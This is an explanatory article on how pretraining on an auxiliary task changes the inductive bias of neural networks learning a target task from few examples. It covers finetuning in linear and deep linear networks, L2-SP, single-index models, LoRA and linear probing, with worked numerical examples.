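# How Pretraining on an Auxiliary Task Lets Neural Networks Learn a New Task from Few Samples

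## The problem: a few examples fit many solutions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the correct outputs, called labels. Labels are often scarce for the task people care about, the *target task*. A hospital may have a few hundred annotated scans of a rare disease, while the web has millions of photographs with categories or captions. The usual remedy is to train in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns an *auxiliary task* (also called the source task) for which data are plentiful, such as sorting photographs into a thousand categories or predicting the next word of a text. It then learns the target task from the few examples available.

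The second stage comes in two main forms. *Finetuning* continues to train all the weights on the target task, starting from their pretrained values. *Linear probing* trains only the last layer and freezes the rest, so the last layer can combine what the network already computes but cannot change it. Both methods commonly start by replacing the last layer, since its old weights were trained to produce the auxiliary task's outputs. The baseline for both is *training from scratch*, which trains the same network on the target task alone, starting from uninformative weights. A related method, *multi-task learning*, trains one network on both tasks at once, with a separate output for each. Lippl and Lindsey (2023) note in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* that, in comparisons on language tasks, whether multi-task learning or pretraining followed by finetuning works better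 depends on the task.

### Why fitting the examples settles so little

Modern networks are usually *overparameterised*, meaning they have more adjustable weights than the training data can determine. The same problem can arise in a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a coefficient and adds up the products. Each training example gives one equation in the coefficients, so 50 examples and 1,000 coefficients give 50 equations in 1,000 unknowns. In general, the solutions form a 950-dimensional space. All of them have zero training error, but most predict poorly on new inputs.

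Large networks have at least as much freedom to fit their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ten-category benchmark, after replacing every label with a random one. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.8% on the test images, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and then about 86% on the test images, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. Training error alone therefore cannot show whether a solution will work on new examples. For a linear model, they describe how to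 construct a solution that won't, by fitting the training data together with test data that has been given random labels.

When many solutions fit the data, the training procedure's *inductive bias* is the preference that determines which one it finds. This preference need not rule out any solution. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a high-order polynomial trained with a heavier penalty on its higher-order coefficients. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients pass through every point, but the straight line has the lowest penalty, so training selects it. The polynomial can still fit a curve if the data need one. In this example, the preference is an explicit part of the training objective. A preference that comes instead from the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser is called *implicit regularisation*.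 This kind matters most for finetuning, where the pretrained weights serve as the initial weights.

### One example and two unknowns

The smallest case is a linear model with two coefficients, a and b, and one training example, the input x = (2, 1) with the label y = 2. The model fits the example when 2a + b = 2. Infinitely many pairs (a, b) satisfy this equation, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4).

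Two natural preferences lead to different solutions. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, √(a² + b²), is (0.8, 0.4). The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, |a| + |b|, is (1, 0), whose norm is 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4). The ℓ2 solution uses both inputs, while the ℓ1 solution uses only one and is called *sparse* because it has few non-zero coefficients. On the new input (0, 1), the ℓ2 solution predicts 0.4 and the sparse one predicts 0. The single training example can't determine which is right, because that depends on whether the true rule uses the second input.

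Plain gradient descent, the standard training method, favors one of these solutions even without an explicit rule for choosing. Each step moves the weights against the slope of the error, and for a linear model with one example, that slope is always a multiple of the input (2, 1). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore always have the form c·(2, 1). Fitting the label requires 4c + c = 2, so c = 0.4, and gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.4). Zhang and colleagues show that, for any number of examples, the solution must be a combination of the training inputs, that only one such combination fits all the labels, and that it is the fitting solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. This argument assumes that the weights start at zero, and pretraining changes that starting point.

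It also depends on the model being linear in its weights. In a *diagonal linear network*, input i passes through one weight uᵢ and then another, vᵢ, so its coefficient is βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. This network can compute the same functions as the linear model, but training finds a different one. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) solves a version in which every coefficient is a difference of two squared weights and all the weights start at the same size α, so the network's output starts at zero. The paper uses *gradient flow*, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which turns training into a differential equation.

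In this network the speed at which a weight changes is proportional to the weight itself, so weights grow exponentially. For the single example above, the coefficients at the end of training are

a = 2α² sinh(2ν) and b = 2α² sinh(ν),

where ν is a number that grows during training until 2a + b = 2. (The function sinh is nearly a straight line close to zero and nearly exponential further out.) If the starting weights are large, a tiny ν is enough, sinh is still on its straight stretch, and a comes out about twice as large as b, just as in the linear model. If they are small, ν has to become large, and a, with its doubled exponent, has fitted the example before b has moved much. With α = 1 the result is (0.80, 0.39). With α = 0.1 it is (0.95, 0.10), and with α = 0.01 it is (0.995, 0.01), almost the sparse solution.

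For any number of inputs and examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow reaches zero training error, it ends at the fitting solution that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, the function q behaves like z²/4, which gives the ℓ2 preference when α is large. For large z, it grows like |z| log|z|, and the whole expression, suitably rescaled, approaches the ℓ1 norm as α shrinks towards zero. A moderately large α gives something very close to the ℓ2 solution, but some problems need an exponentially small α before the ℓ1 solution appears. Small starting weights also slow training, because the slope of the error is zero when all the weights are zero.

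The theorem also covers unequal starting weights. When they are large, the penalty on a coefficient is its square divided by the square of that input's starting weight, so an input with a larger starting weight is penalized less for the same coefficient. In the limit of very small starting weights, the differences between them stop mattering. An auxiliary task can affect a later one through unequal starting weights, because pretraining leaves some weights much larger than others. A separate section covers the penalty that results after pretraining.

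### Lazy and rich training

The two ends of this scale are called the *lazy regime* and the *rich regime*, terms that apply to neural networks in general. A *feature* is a function of the input that the network computes and can use for its output, such as one of the input numbers in a linear model or the presence of an edge or a texture in an image network. In the lazy regime, the features φⱼ hardly change during training, and the network acts like regression on fixed features, learning only the weights Wⱼ in the sum Σⱼ Wⱼφⱼ(x). In the rich regime, the features themselves change to suit the task. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy" and showed that scaling up the output of nearly any model can push it into this regime, provided that the output starts near zero. Overparameterisation by itself is not the cause. *Statistical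 Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that the initial scale, the learning rate and the width together determine the regime for very wide networks.

Theorists often compare the regimes in a *teacher-student model*, where a known function, the teacher, labels the data and a network, the student, is trained to recover it. Chizat and colleagues used a teacher with three hidden units and a student with fifty, and trained the student on 1,000 points, each with 100 input numbers. As they increased the size of the student's initial weights, its error on new points rose until it matched that of regression on fixed features. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports a similar contrast for networks trained on the exclusive-or of two inputs, with part of the input range held out of training. Only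 the rich networks gave correct answers on the held-out part. They had learned to ignore irrelevant inputs, whereas the lazy networks spread all inputs randomly across their hidden layer.

The gap also appears in ordinary image networks. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues got 90% and 91% test accuracy from two standard networks, but only 62% and 57% from lazy versions of them. Much of that shortfall was a failure to optimise, since the lazy versions reached only 61% and 55% on their training data, and earlier methods with fixed features had already reached 82% to 84% test accuracy. Woodworth and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at many initial scales. Every network fitted the training set perfectly. Test error was about 1.4% at small scales and 2.4% at large ones, compared with 2.7% when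 they trained only the output layer. The standard initialisation was close to the boundary between the regimes.

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that learned features can beat any fixed set, without assumptions about which inputs occur. Earlier proofs of this kind each assumed a particular distribution of inputs. The result concerns yes-or-no rules on m blocks of bits, where the answer is yes if at least one block satisfies its own list of conditions. A linear classifier on fixed features needs at least 2^(cm) features to express every such rule, where c is a constant. A two-layer network trained by a gradient method learns any of the rules in a number of operations whose exponent grows only like m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The example is still a designed one, with a network whose blocks match the blocks of the input.

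### How many examples a good preference saves

*Generalisation error* measures how badly a trained model does on new data. Zhang and colleagues define it as test error minus training error, which is just the test error if the model fits its training data perfectly. In a linear teacher-student model, a convenient measure is the squared distance between the teacher's and student's coefficients, which *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) uses. *Sample complexity* is the number of training examples needed to bring generalisation error below a given level.

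A suitable inductive bias can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn a rule. Woodworth and colleagues point out that when only r of a linear rule's d inputs matter, the ℓ1 solution, which training reaches from very small initial weights, needs on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d. With a thousand inputs and ten that matter, that is about 70 examples against 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The saving depends on the rule being sparse. If all thousand inputs matter equally, a preference for sparse solutions doesn't help.

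The factor log d roughly reflects the extra samples needed to find out which inputs matter. A network that has already learned a related task might not need those extra samples.

### What two tasks can have in common

That depends on what the two tasks share, and "shared structure" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Suppose the auxiliary task depends on five inputs through the coefficients (3, −1, 2, 0, 0).

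- Close weights: the target task has nearly the same coefficients, say (2.9, −1.1, 2, 0, 0). The pretrained solution is almost right already, and finetuning has only a short way to go.
- Common features: the target task uses the same three inputs with unrelated coefficients, say (−1, 4, 0.5, 0, 0). The old coefficients are wrong, but the information about which inputs matter is still good.
- A common subset of features: the target task uses only some of them, say (0, 4, 0, 0, 0). A learner then gains by keeping to the inherited features and gains again by choosing among them.

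A method that exploits one kind of similarity can miss another. Keeping the coefficients close to their pretrained values helps in the first case and hurts in the other two. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) therefore models pretraining as partial information about which inputs matter, without assuming that the inherited coefficients are accurate. In a deep network, the features are internal functions of the input rather than the inputs themselves, but the same distinctions apply.

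If the target task depends only on the fourth input, a network that has learned to favour the first three may use them to fit the few target examples and get other examples wrong. *Negative transfer* means doing worse on the target task than training from scratch would. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) argues for comparing the same algorithm with and without the auxiliary data, and calls the transfer negative if the error is higher with them. Comparing the algorithm with the best possible method for the target task would combine the harm done by the auxiliary data with the weakness of the algorithm.

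By this definition, whether an auxiliary task helps or harms also depends on how much target data there is. With no labelled target examples, the baseline is close to guessing, so almost any auxiliary task looks helpful. With many examples, the baseline is strong, and even an auxiliary task that differs slightly from the target task can do harm. But Wang and colleagues add that more target data also make it easier to detect which part of the auxiliary task carries over, so a good enough method could benefit from the extra data.

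## Starting from the pretrained weights

In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights only by adding linear combinations of the training inputs, whatever the starting weights. Finetuning therefore changes only the part of the pretrained weights that lies in the span of the training inputs and leaves the rest as it was after pretraining.

### What gradient descent leaves alone

The earlier example, with one input (2, 1) and one label 2, shows this in two dimensions. Suppose the target task's true coefficients are (0.6, 0.8) and pretraining on the auxiliary task gave (0.3, 0.4). The pretrained weights predict 1 for the training input. Gradient descent adds a multiple of the input, c·(2, 1), which raises the prediction by 5c, so it stops at c = 0.2 with the weights (0.7, 0.6). Training from zero gives (0.8, 0.4). Both solutions fit the example, but the squared distance from the true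 coefficients is 0.05 for the finetuned weights and 0.20 for the weights trained from zero.

The general case works the same way. Write θS for the source task's coefficients and θT for the target's. Any weight vector is the sum of a part inside the *span* of the training inputs (the set of all their combinations) and a part at right angles to all of them. The part at right angles has no effect on the training predictions, so the training error has no slope in that direction and gradient descent never moves it. Inside the span, only the target's own coefficients fit all the labels. Finetuning therefore ends at

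γ = P∥θT + P⊥θS,

where P∥ keeps the part of a vector inside the span and P⊥ keeps the rest.

Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, build on this formula, which they credit to earlier work. They assume that pretraining has learned θS exactly, that the target labels contain no noise and that finetuning fits them perfectly. The expected squared error on a new input is then

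R(γ) = ‖Σ^(1/2) P⊥(θT − θS)‖²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. The error depends only on the difference between source and target in directions that the target examples don't cover. A large difference inside the span costs nothing, because the examples correct it.

### The threshold for a useful start

The formula becomes very simple when the inputs are *isotropic*, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. A random sample of n examples with d inputs each covers n of the d dimensions, and on average a fraction 1 − n/d of any fixed vector's squared length lies outside them. The expected errors are

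(1 − n/d)·‖θT − θS‖² for finetuning and (1 − n/d)·‖θT‖² for training from scratch.

Suppose there are 500 input dimensions, 50 target examples, and coefficient vectors of length 1. Task alignment is then the inner product of θS and θT, and ‖θT − θS‖² equals 2 minus twice the alignment. At an alignment of 0.8, finetuning has an expected error of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Training from scratch has an expected error of 0.9 and would need 320 examples to reach 0.36. At an alignment of 0.3, the finetuned error is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. This is worse than training from scratch (negative transfer) and worse than predicting zero for every input, which has an error of 1.

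Expanding the square shows where the boundary lies. Finetuning wins if and only if

2⟨θS, θT⟩ > ‖θS‖²,

which for vectors of equal length means an alignment above 1/2. Two tasks can point in broadly the same direction and still fail this test.

We can also apply the condition to the three kinds of similarity from the previous section, where the source coefficients were (3, −1, 2, 0, 0), with a squared length of 14. For the target with close weights, (2.9, −1.1, 2, 0, 0), twice the inner product is 27.6, well above 14, so finetuning does much better than training from scratch. For the target with the same three inputs but unrelated coefficients, (−1, 4, 0.5, 0, 0), it is −12, and the finetuned model's expected error is about 2.5 times the error from scratch. For the target that uses only the second input, it is −8, so finetuning is again worse. A linear model finetuned by plain gradient descent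 starts from the source coefficients, including their signs, and cannot transfer only the information about which inputs matter. Using that information requires a network whose weights multiply each other, which later sections cover.

This holds only when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. Once n reaches d, the examples usually span the whole space, so P⊥ is zero and finetuning and training from scratch reach the same solution. The benefit of pretraining shrinks linearly as n approaches d. In the example with alignment 0.8, it is 0.54 at 50 examples, 0.3 at 250 and zero at 500.

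### Noise in the auxiliary task

Real pretraining never recovers θS exactly. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, works out what happens when the source model itself comes from n₀ noisy examples, fewer than the number of inputs d. With isotropic Gaussian inputs and no regularisation in either stage, finetuning beats training from scratch if and only if

2⟨θS, θT⟩ > ‖θS‖² + σ₀²·d/(d − n₀ − 1),

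where σ₀² is the variance of the noise in the source labels.

Suppose again that there are 500 inputs and that both vectors have length 1, and let the noise variance be 0.1. With 250 source examples, the extra term is 0.1 × 500/249, or about 0.2, which raises the alignment needed for transfer to help from 0.5 to 0.6. With 450 source examples, the term is about 1.02 and the alignment needed is 1.01, which no two vectors of equal length can reach, so transfer cannot help. This happens because the source model fits its noisy labels exactly, and with 450 examples and 500 coefficients it can do so only with large, erratic weights. At an alignment of 0.8 and with 50 noise-free target examples, the expected error is 0.86 after 50 source examples, 0.72 after 250 and 1.24 after 450, compared with 0.9 from scratch. The damage occurs when fitting is unregularised and the number of examples is close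 to the number of coefficients. A penalty on the size of the source weights reduces it.

Hedges's condition does not depend on the number of target examples or the noise in their labels. Both methods make the same error inside the span, because they fit the same noisy labels there. Their errors differ outside the span, but isotropic data multiplies both by the same factor, 1 − n/d, which cancels from the comparison. The amount of target data therefore changes how much transfer helps or hurts, but not whether it helps. Hedges concludes that if transfer helps with 10 target samples, it helps with 10,000. This holds only if the model has more than 10,000 inputs, since otherwise the two methods give the same answer.

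### Strong and weak directions in the data

Real inputs are not isotropic. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so images vary a lot in a few directions and little in most others. Shachaf and colleagues proved an upper bound on the finetuned error that reflects this. As the number of target examples n grows, the contribution of the source-target difference to the bound shrinks roughly like n^(−1.5) in the high-variance directions, but only like n^(−0.5) in the low-variance ones.

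They tested this with 1,000-dimensional inputs that had 50 strong directions, with variance 1.5, and 950 weak ones, with variance 0.3. In one setting, source and target differed only in the weak directions. In the other, they differed only in the strong ones. The length of the difference was the same in both. With very few target examples, agreement in the strong directions gave the lower error, since a mistake there adds five times as much to the error. With more examples, agreement in the weak directions gave the lower error. The data soon corrected mistakes in the 50 strong directions, and the error fell to zero well before there were 1,000 examples, while mistakes spread over the 950 weak directions took longer to correct. So even when two auxiliary tasks are equally far from the target, which one is better can depend on the amount of target data.

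The better choice between finetuning and training from scratch can flip in the same way. Suppose that θT lies entirely in the strong directions and has length 1, and that θS equals θT plus a stray component of squared length 2 in the weak directions. Before any target training, the pretrained model has an error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, compared with 1.5 for a model with zero weights. After a few hundred examples, the model trained from scratch has learned nearly all of θT, while the finetuned one still has much of the stray component. Wang and colleagues described this switch from help to harm, which occurs in a linear model only if the directions differ in strength.

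Shachaf and colleagues also tested whether their bound predicts which transfers work on real images. They trained linear models to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 2 and 3, then finetuned them on another pair, such as 5 and 6. Across 20 pairs of tasks with 15 target examples each, the squared distance between the source and target weights explained 68% of the variation in test accuracy. An earlier bound, adapted to finetuning, explained 75%, and their own, with the two strongest directions treated separately, explained 89%. The experiment shows only that the bound ranks transfers well, because the bounds are far too loose to predict the accuracies themselves.

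### Pulling the weights back to the start

The formula for γ describes finetuning that runs until it fits every example. In practice, people usually add *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that this makes little sense after pretraining, because it drives the network away from the very weights it started from. Their alternative, *L2-SP* (SP stands for "starting point"), penalises the distance from the pretrained weights w⁰ instead:

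Ω(w) = (α/2)·‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)·‖w_new‖².

Here w stands for the inherited weights and w_new for those of the new last layer, which has no pretrained values. The constants α and β set the strengths of the two penalties.

To see what the penalty does, Li and colleagues approximated the target error near its minimum w* by a quadratic bowl. Along each axis of the bowl, with curvature λ, the penalised solution is

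λ/(λ + α) · w* + α/(λ + α) · w⁰.

In directions that the target data strongly constrain, λ is large and the solution lies near w*. In flat directions, it stays near the pretrained value. For a linear model with a very small α, the solution reproduces γ, which has the target's coefficients inside the span and the source's outside it. L2-SP makes this sharp division gradual, which is useful if the target labels are noisy.

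Li and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-101, a deep image network, on either everyday objects (ImageNet) or scenes (Places 365), then finetuned it. When the pretraining source was the one more similar to the target, L2-SP beat weight decay on every target they tried. It raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. On a set of 257 object categories, the gain was 2.0 points with 30 training images per category and 1.1 points with 60, which fits the idea that a good starting point matters most when data are scarce. Freezing the first layers improved finetuning with weight decay considerably, but never enough to beat L2-SP. L2-SP also preserved more of the network's original ability. After finetuning on indoor scenes, the network's accuracy on Places 365, measured with its original last layer, fell by 24.1 points with weight decay and 5.3 points with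 L2-SP.

In a deep network, the starting point and the penalty's reference point are separate choices. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Grachten and Chacón used the same penalty but started from random weights, and got results similar to training from scratch. In a linear model, starting from random or pretrained weights would lead to the same solution, because a penalised linear regression has only one minimum.

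### How long the source weights should be

L2-SP takes the pretrained weights as they come. But the threshold of 1/2 comes partly from the length of θS. If the learner could multiply the source weights by any number c before finetuning, the best choice would be the c that minimises ‖θT − cθS‖², which is

ρ = ⟨θS, θT⟩/‖θS‖².

If the source and target weight vectors have length 1, scaling the source weights by their alignment ρ reduces the squared distance between the two from 2 − 2ρ to 1 − ρ². In the example with 500 inputs and 50 target examples, this lowers the error at alignment 0.3 from 1.26 to 0.82, slightly below the 0.9 from training from scratch. At alignment 0.8, the error drops from 0.36 to 0.32. In this noiseless setting, starting from correctly scaled source weights is never worse than starting from zero, so source weights do harm only when they are too long for how well they align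 with the target weights. But ρ is not known in advance, and estimating it requires target data.

Hedges used this observation to derive a result about how to train the source model. The setting is a linear source model trained with a penalty on its squared weights, then finetuned with L2-SP on isotropic data. A stronger source penalty suppresses noise but also shrinks the source weights. In the limit of many inputs and many examples, Hedges proved that for every ρ there is one source penalty that gives the best transfer, and that it differs from the best penalty for the source task unless ρ is exactly 1. The proof treats the source task as transfer to a target equal to the source. Let x be the average share of θS that the penalised source model recovers. The best x for transfer solves G(x) = ⟨θS, θT⟩, and the best x for the source task solves G(x) = ‖θS‖², with the same increasing function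 G. For ρ between 0 and 1, the best x for transfer is therefore smaller, so the source model needs a stronger penalty than the one that is best for its own task. For ρ above 1, where the target is longer than the source along the shared direction, it needs a weaker one.

A simulation with 500 inputs, 250 source examples and 50 target examples agreed with the theory. At ρ = 0.8, the best source penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best penalty for the source task. At ρ = 1 the two were equal, and at ρ = 1.2 the best penalty for transfer was about 0.7 times the other.

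Hedges then split three standard datasets into auxiliary and target tasks and trained small nonlinear networks on them, varying the weight decay during pretraining but keeping the finetuning recipe fixed.

| Data | Auxiliary task | Target task | Best source weight decay for the auxiliary task | Best source weight decay for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0, 3, 6, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, with 10% of the data | about 0.00001 | about 0.01 |
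| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | five kinds of animal | four vehicles and horses, with 5% of the data | about 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | computing and science | recreation, debate and other topics, with 10% of the data | about 0.00001 | about 0.001 |

Transfer favoured the stronger penalty every time. The largest setting that Hedges tried was 0.01, so the optimum for the two image datasets may be higher. The experiments support the explanation less strongly than the effect, because weight decay also changes which features a nonlinear network learns, and Hedges did not measure the alignment of the tasks. No nonlinear experiment showed the opposite case, in which transfer favours a weaker penalty.

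### Depth corrects the length

A deep linear network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in a row. It can compute only linear functions, but finetuning one gives a different result from finetuning a single layer. Shachaf and colleagues analysed such networks with L layers, trained by gradient flow from very small random weights before pretraining. Small initial weights keep neighbouring layers matched in size throughout training. The finetuned coefficients β then satisfy

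β = P∥θT + (‖β‖/‖θS‖)^((L−1)/L) · P⊥θS.

For L = 1 the extra factor is 1 and the formula reduces to γ. With more layers, the first layer's component outside the span still doesn't change, just as with a single layer. But the later layers grow or shrink as they fit the target examples, and they multiply everything the first layer passes on, including that component. As L grows, the factor approaches ‖P∥θT‖/‖P∥θS‖, the ratio of target length to source length within the span. The network learns this ratio from the target examples, and the same rescaling applies in the directions they don't cover.

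In the two-input example, the source weights (0.3, 0.4) point in the same direction as the target (0.6, 0.8) but are half as long. After training on one sample, a single layer ends at (0.7, 0.6), a two-layer network at about (0.66, 0.68), and a very deep network at the target.

Depth helps only with a mismatch in length. If source and target already have the same length, the factor is close to 1 when there are many target examples, and an alignment of 0.3 still gives an error of about 1.26. Shachaf and colleagues tested this with a target that was a scaled copy of the source plus noise, using a tenth as many examples as input dimensions. Depth made no difference when the scale was about 1, and the advantage of deeper networks grew with the scale.

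The same analysis shows how freezing layers can limit finetuning. If the network starts from tiny weights and learns a single source task, its first layer passes on only one number per input, the source task's prediction. If that layer is then frozen, finetuning can only rescale the source function, however many target examples there are. In the paper's experiment with two-layer networks, the frozen network's error stayed constant as the target data grew, while full finetuning needed fewer examples than training from scratch. Larger initial weights or several source tasks would leave more features in the first layer for finetuning to use. The next section covers frozen features in less extreme cases.

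### Finding a hidden direction

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, and the available results depend heavily on the setting. For a wide two-layer network in the lazy regime, with linear source and target functions, Shachaf and colleagues bounded the error after finetuning by 6‖θT − θS‖/√n plus a small term. The corresponding bound for training from scratch is 3√2·‖θT‖/√n. The finetuning bound is lower when ‖θT − θS‖ < ‖θT‖/√2, which for vectors of equal length requires an alignment above 3/4. Shachaf and colleagues call this the exact condition for preferring finetuning, but both expressions are upper bounds, so the network with the lower bound need not have the lower error.

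For a single-layer linear model with isotropic inputs, pretraining multiplies the expected error by some factor, but learning the target exactly still takes as many examples as there are input dimensions, unless the source weights already equal the target's. Pretraining can save many more examples in a *single-index model*, whose target is y = φ(θ·x), a nonlinear function φ of the input's component along one hidden direction θ. The learner has to find θ among d dimensions, and when d is large, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to it. With d = 1,000, the typical overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

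How serious this is depends on φ. With Gaussian inputs, any well-behaved φ is a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) defines the *information exponent* k as the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero weight in this sum. It is 1 for a straight line or the common ReLU function, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. Near a random start, the part of the gradient that points towards the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1. For k = 3, this factor is about 0.001 at an overlap of 0.03 and 0.25 at an overlap of 0.5. Training from scratch therefore begins with a long search in which the overlap barely grows, and then finishes quickly.

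Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, calculate how many examples a single-layer network needs when trained by online stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new example per step. From a random start, the network needs about d^(k−1)·(log d)² examples. If pretraining on a related task gives it an overlap that doesn't shrink as d grows, it needs only slightly more than d, whatever the value of k. With 1,000 inputs and k = 3, that is somewhat over a thousand examples instead of more than a million. The paper also covers pretraining on unlabelled inputs and includes some settings in which pretraining reduces the number of examples exponentially compared with a random start.

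*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the simplifications of earlier analyses, also needs roughly d^(k−1) steps from a random start when k is above 2. Much of this slowness comes from using each example only once. If φ is a polynomial, gradient descent that passes over the data several times needs only about d·log d examples from scratch, according to results that *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) cites. Compared with that method, pretraining reduces the number of examples by a logarithmic factor instead of a power of d.

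The benefit also depends on finetuning the pretrained direction. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction added to them. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) studied a single-index model whose frozen weights already have an overlap μ with the hidden direction. The correction starts small and in a random direction, so training still has to align it with the hidden direction. Better frozen weights leave less error to guide this search. For a linear φ, the guiding signal is proportional to 1 − μ, and according to the paper's formula, the search takes about fifty times longer at μ = 0.9 than at μ = 0.1.

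A model with a longer search can still have lower error. In the linear case, the expected error before any finetuning is (1 − μ)², so the model with μ = 0.9 begins at 0.01 and the one with μ = 0.1 at 0.81. The delay matters only to someone who needs the last bit of accuracy. However, Nwemadji and colleagues proved that when φ is a Hermite polynomial of odd degree 3 or more, the search never ends for at least one value of μ. Training first on squared labels and then on the original ones removes this obstacle.

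They found a similar pattern in a small vision transformer that they pretrained on one image dataset and adapted to another with LoRA. When they pretrained it on handwritten letters and adapted it to pictures of clothing, accuracy on the letters rose from 91.1% to 93.3% between an early checkpoint and the last one, but accuracy on the clothing after adaptation fell from 80.2% to 77.5%. When they pretrained it on photographs and adapted it to house numbers, the latest of three checkpoints did best on the photographs but worst on the house numbers, with 35.6% accuracy compared with 40.3% for the earliest. Their theory covers only a single hidden direction, so it can't establish that the same stalled search caused these losses.

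## Features learned on the auxiliary task

A network with hidden layers can transfer the features it has learned as well as its coefficients, which are all a single-layer model can transfer. The target task may need only a new combination of those features. Linear probing relies entirely on finding such a combination, because it freezes the features and fits one output weight for each. With 500 inputs and 10 pretrained features, it fits 10 weights instead of the 500 a single-layer model would need.

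A standard result about regression shows what this saves. Suppose the inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, the target coefficients have length 1, and the features are k independent linear functions of the input. Let m be the fraction of the target's squared length that the features can't express. With n target examples and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is

m + (σ² + m)·k/(n − k − 1).

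More target data does not reduce the first term. The second is the error from estimating k weights, and it includes m because the missing part of the target acts like extra noise. If 10 features cover the whole target, 50 examples with a noise variance of 0.04 give an error of about 0.01, compared with 0.90 for training from scratch on all 500 inputs. If the features cover only half of the target, the error is 0.64 and can never fall below 0.5. The error therefore depends on which features the network learns in pretraining.

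### Collapse onto the source direction

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, solved this problem for deep linear networks that learn a single source task from unlimited data, starting from very small weights. Such a network keeps exactly one feature.

After pretraining from tiny initial weights, every hidden unit computes roughly a multiple of the source function θS·x, and the other 499 dimensions of the input are lost. This happens because gradient flow conserves the difference between WₗᵀWₗ and Wₗ₊₁Wₗ₊₁ᵀ, where W₁, W₂ and so on are the weight matrices in order. With tiny initial weights this difference is almost zero, so the two products stay nearly equal throughout training. The last layer has a single output, so its weight matrix is a single column and its product has rank one (only one independent row). The layer before it must then be nearly rank one too, and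 the same argument applies back to the first layer. Since the whole network computes θS·x after pretraining, the one input direction that the first layer keeps is θS.

Linear probing can then only choose a multiple of the source function. Let both coefficient vectors have length 1, and let θ without a subscript be the angle between them, so that the task alignment is cos θ. The expected error is

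sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2),

which is the general formula with k = 1 and m = sin²θ.

With 500 inputs, an alignment of 0.8 and no label noise, sin²θ is 0.36, and probing can't reach a lower error than that. With 50 target examples, probing has an error of about 0.37 and training from scratch has an error of 0.9. With 400 examples, probing has barely improved, to 0.36, while training from scratch has reached 0.2. Full finetuning can go below 0.36 because it can change the features. By the formula in the previous section, its error is 0.36 with 50 examples and 0.08 with 400.

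Probing is safer than finetuning when the tasks are poorly aligned. It learns the multiple of θS from the target examples, and on average that multiple is cos θ, the best possible one. At an alignment of 0.3 with 50 examples, probing has an error of 0.93, slightly worse than training from scratch, while full finetuning has an error of 1.26. For probing, an alignment of −0.8 is as good as 0.8, since the output weight can change sign.

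*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) proves a version of the floor that doesn't depend on linearity. It considers a source and a target that share the same data but have different loss functions. Suppose the source loss requires only the average outcome for each input, and the frozen representation keeps nothing else. Two inputs with the same average but different spreads of outcomes then have the same representation, so no output layer, linear or not, can distinguish them for a target that depends on the spread. The theorem applies only to representations that have discarded everything the source doesn't need. Low source error doesn't guarantee this, because a network can solve the source task and still keep extra information.

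### When frozen features hurt

Without label noise, training from scratch has an error of 1 − n/d and probing has an error of about sin²θ. For large n and d, probing is therefore worse if and only if

n/d > cos²θ.

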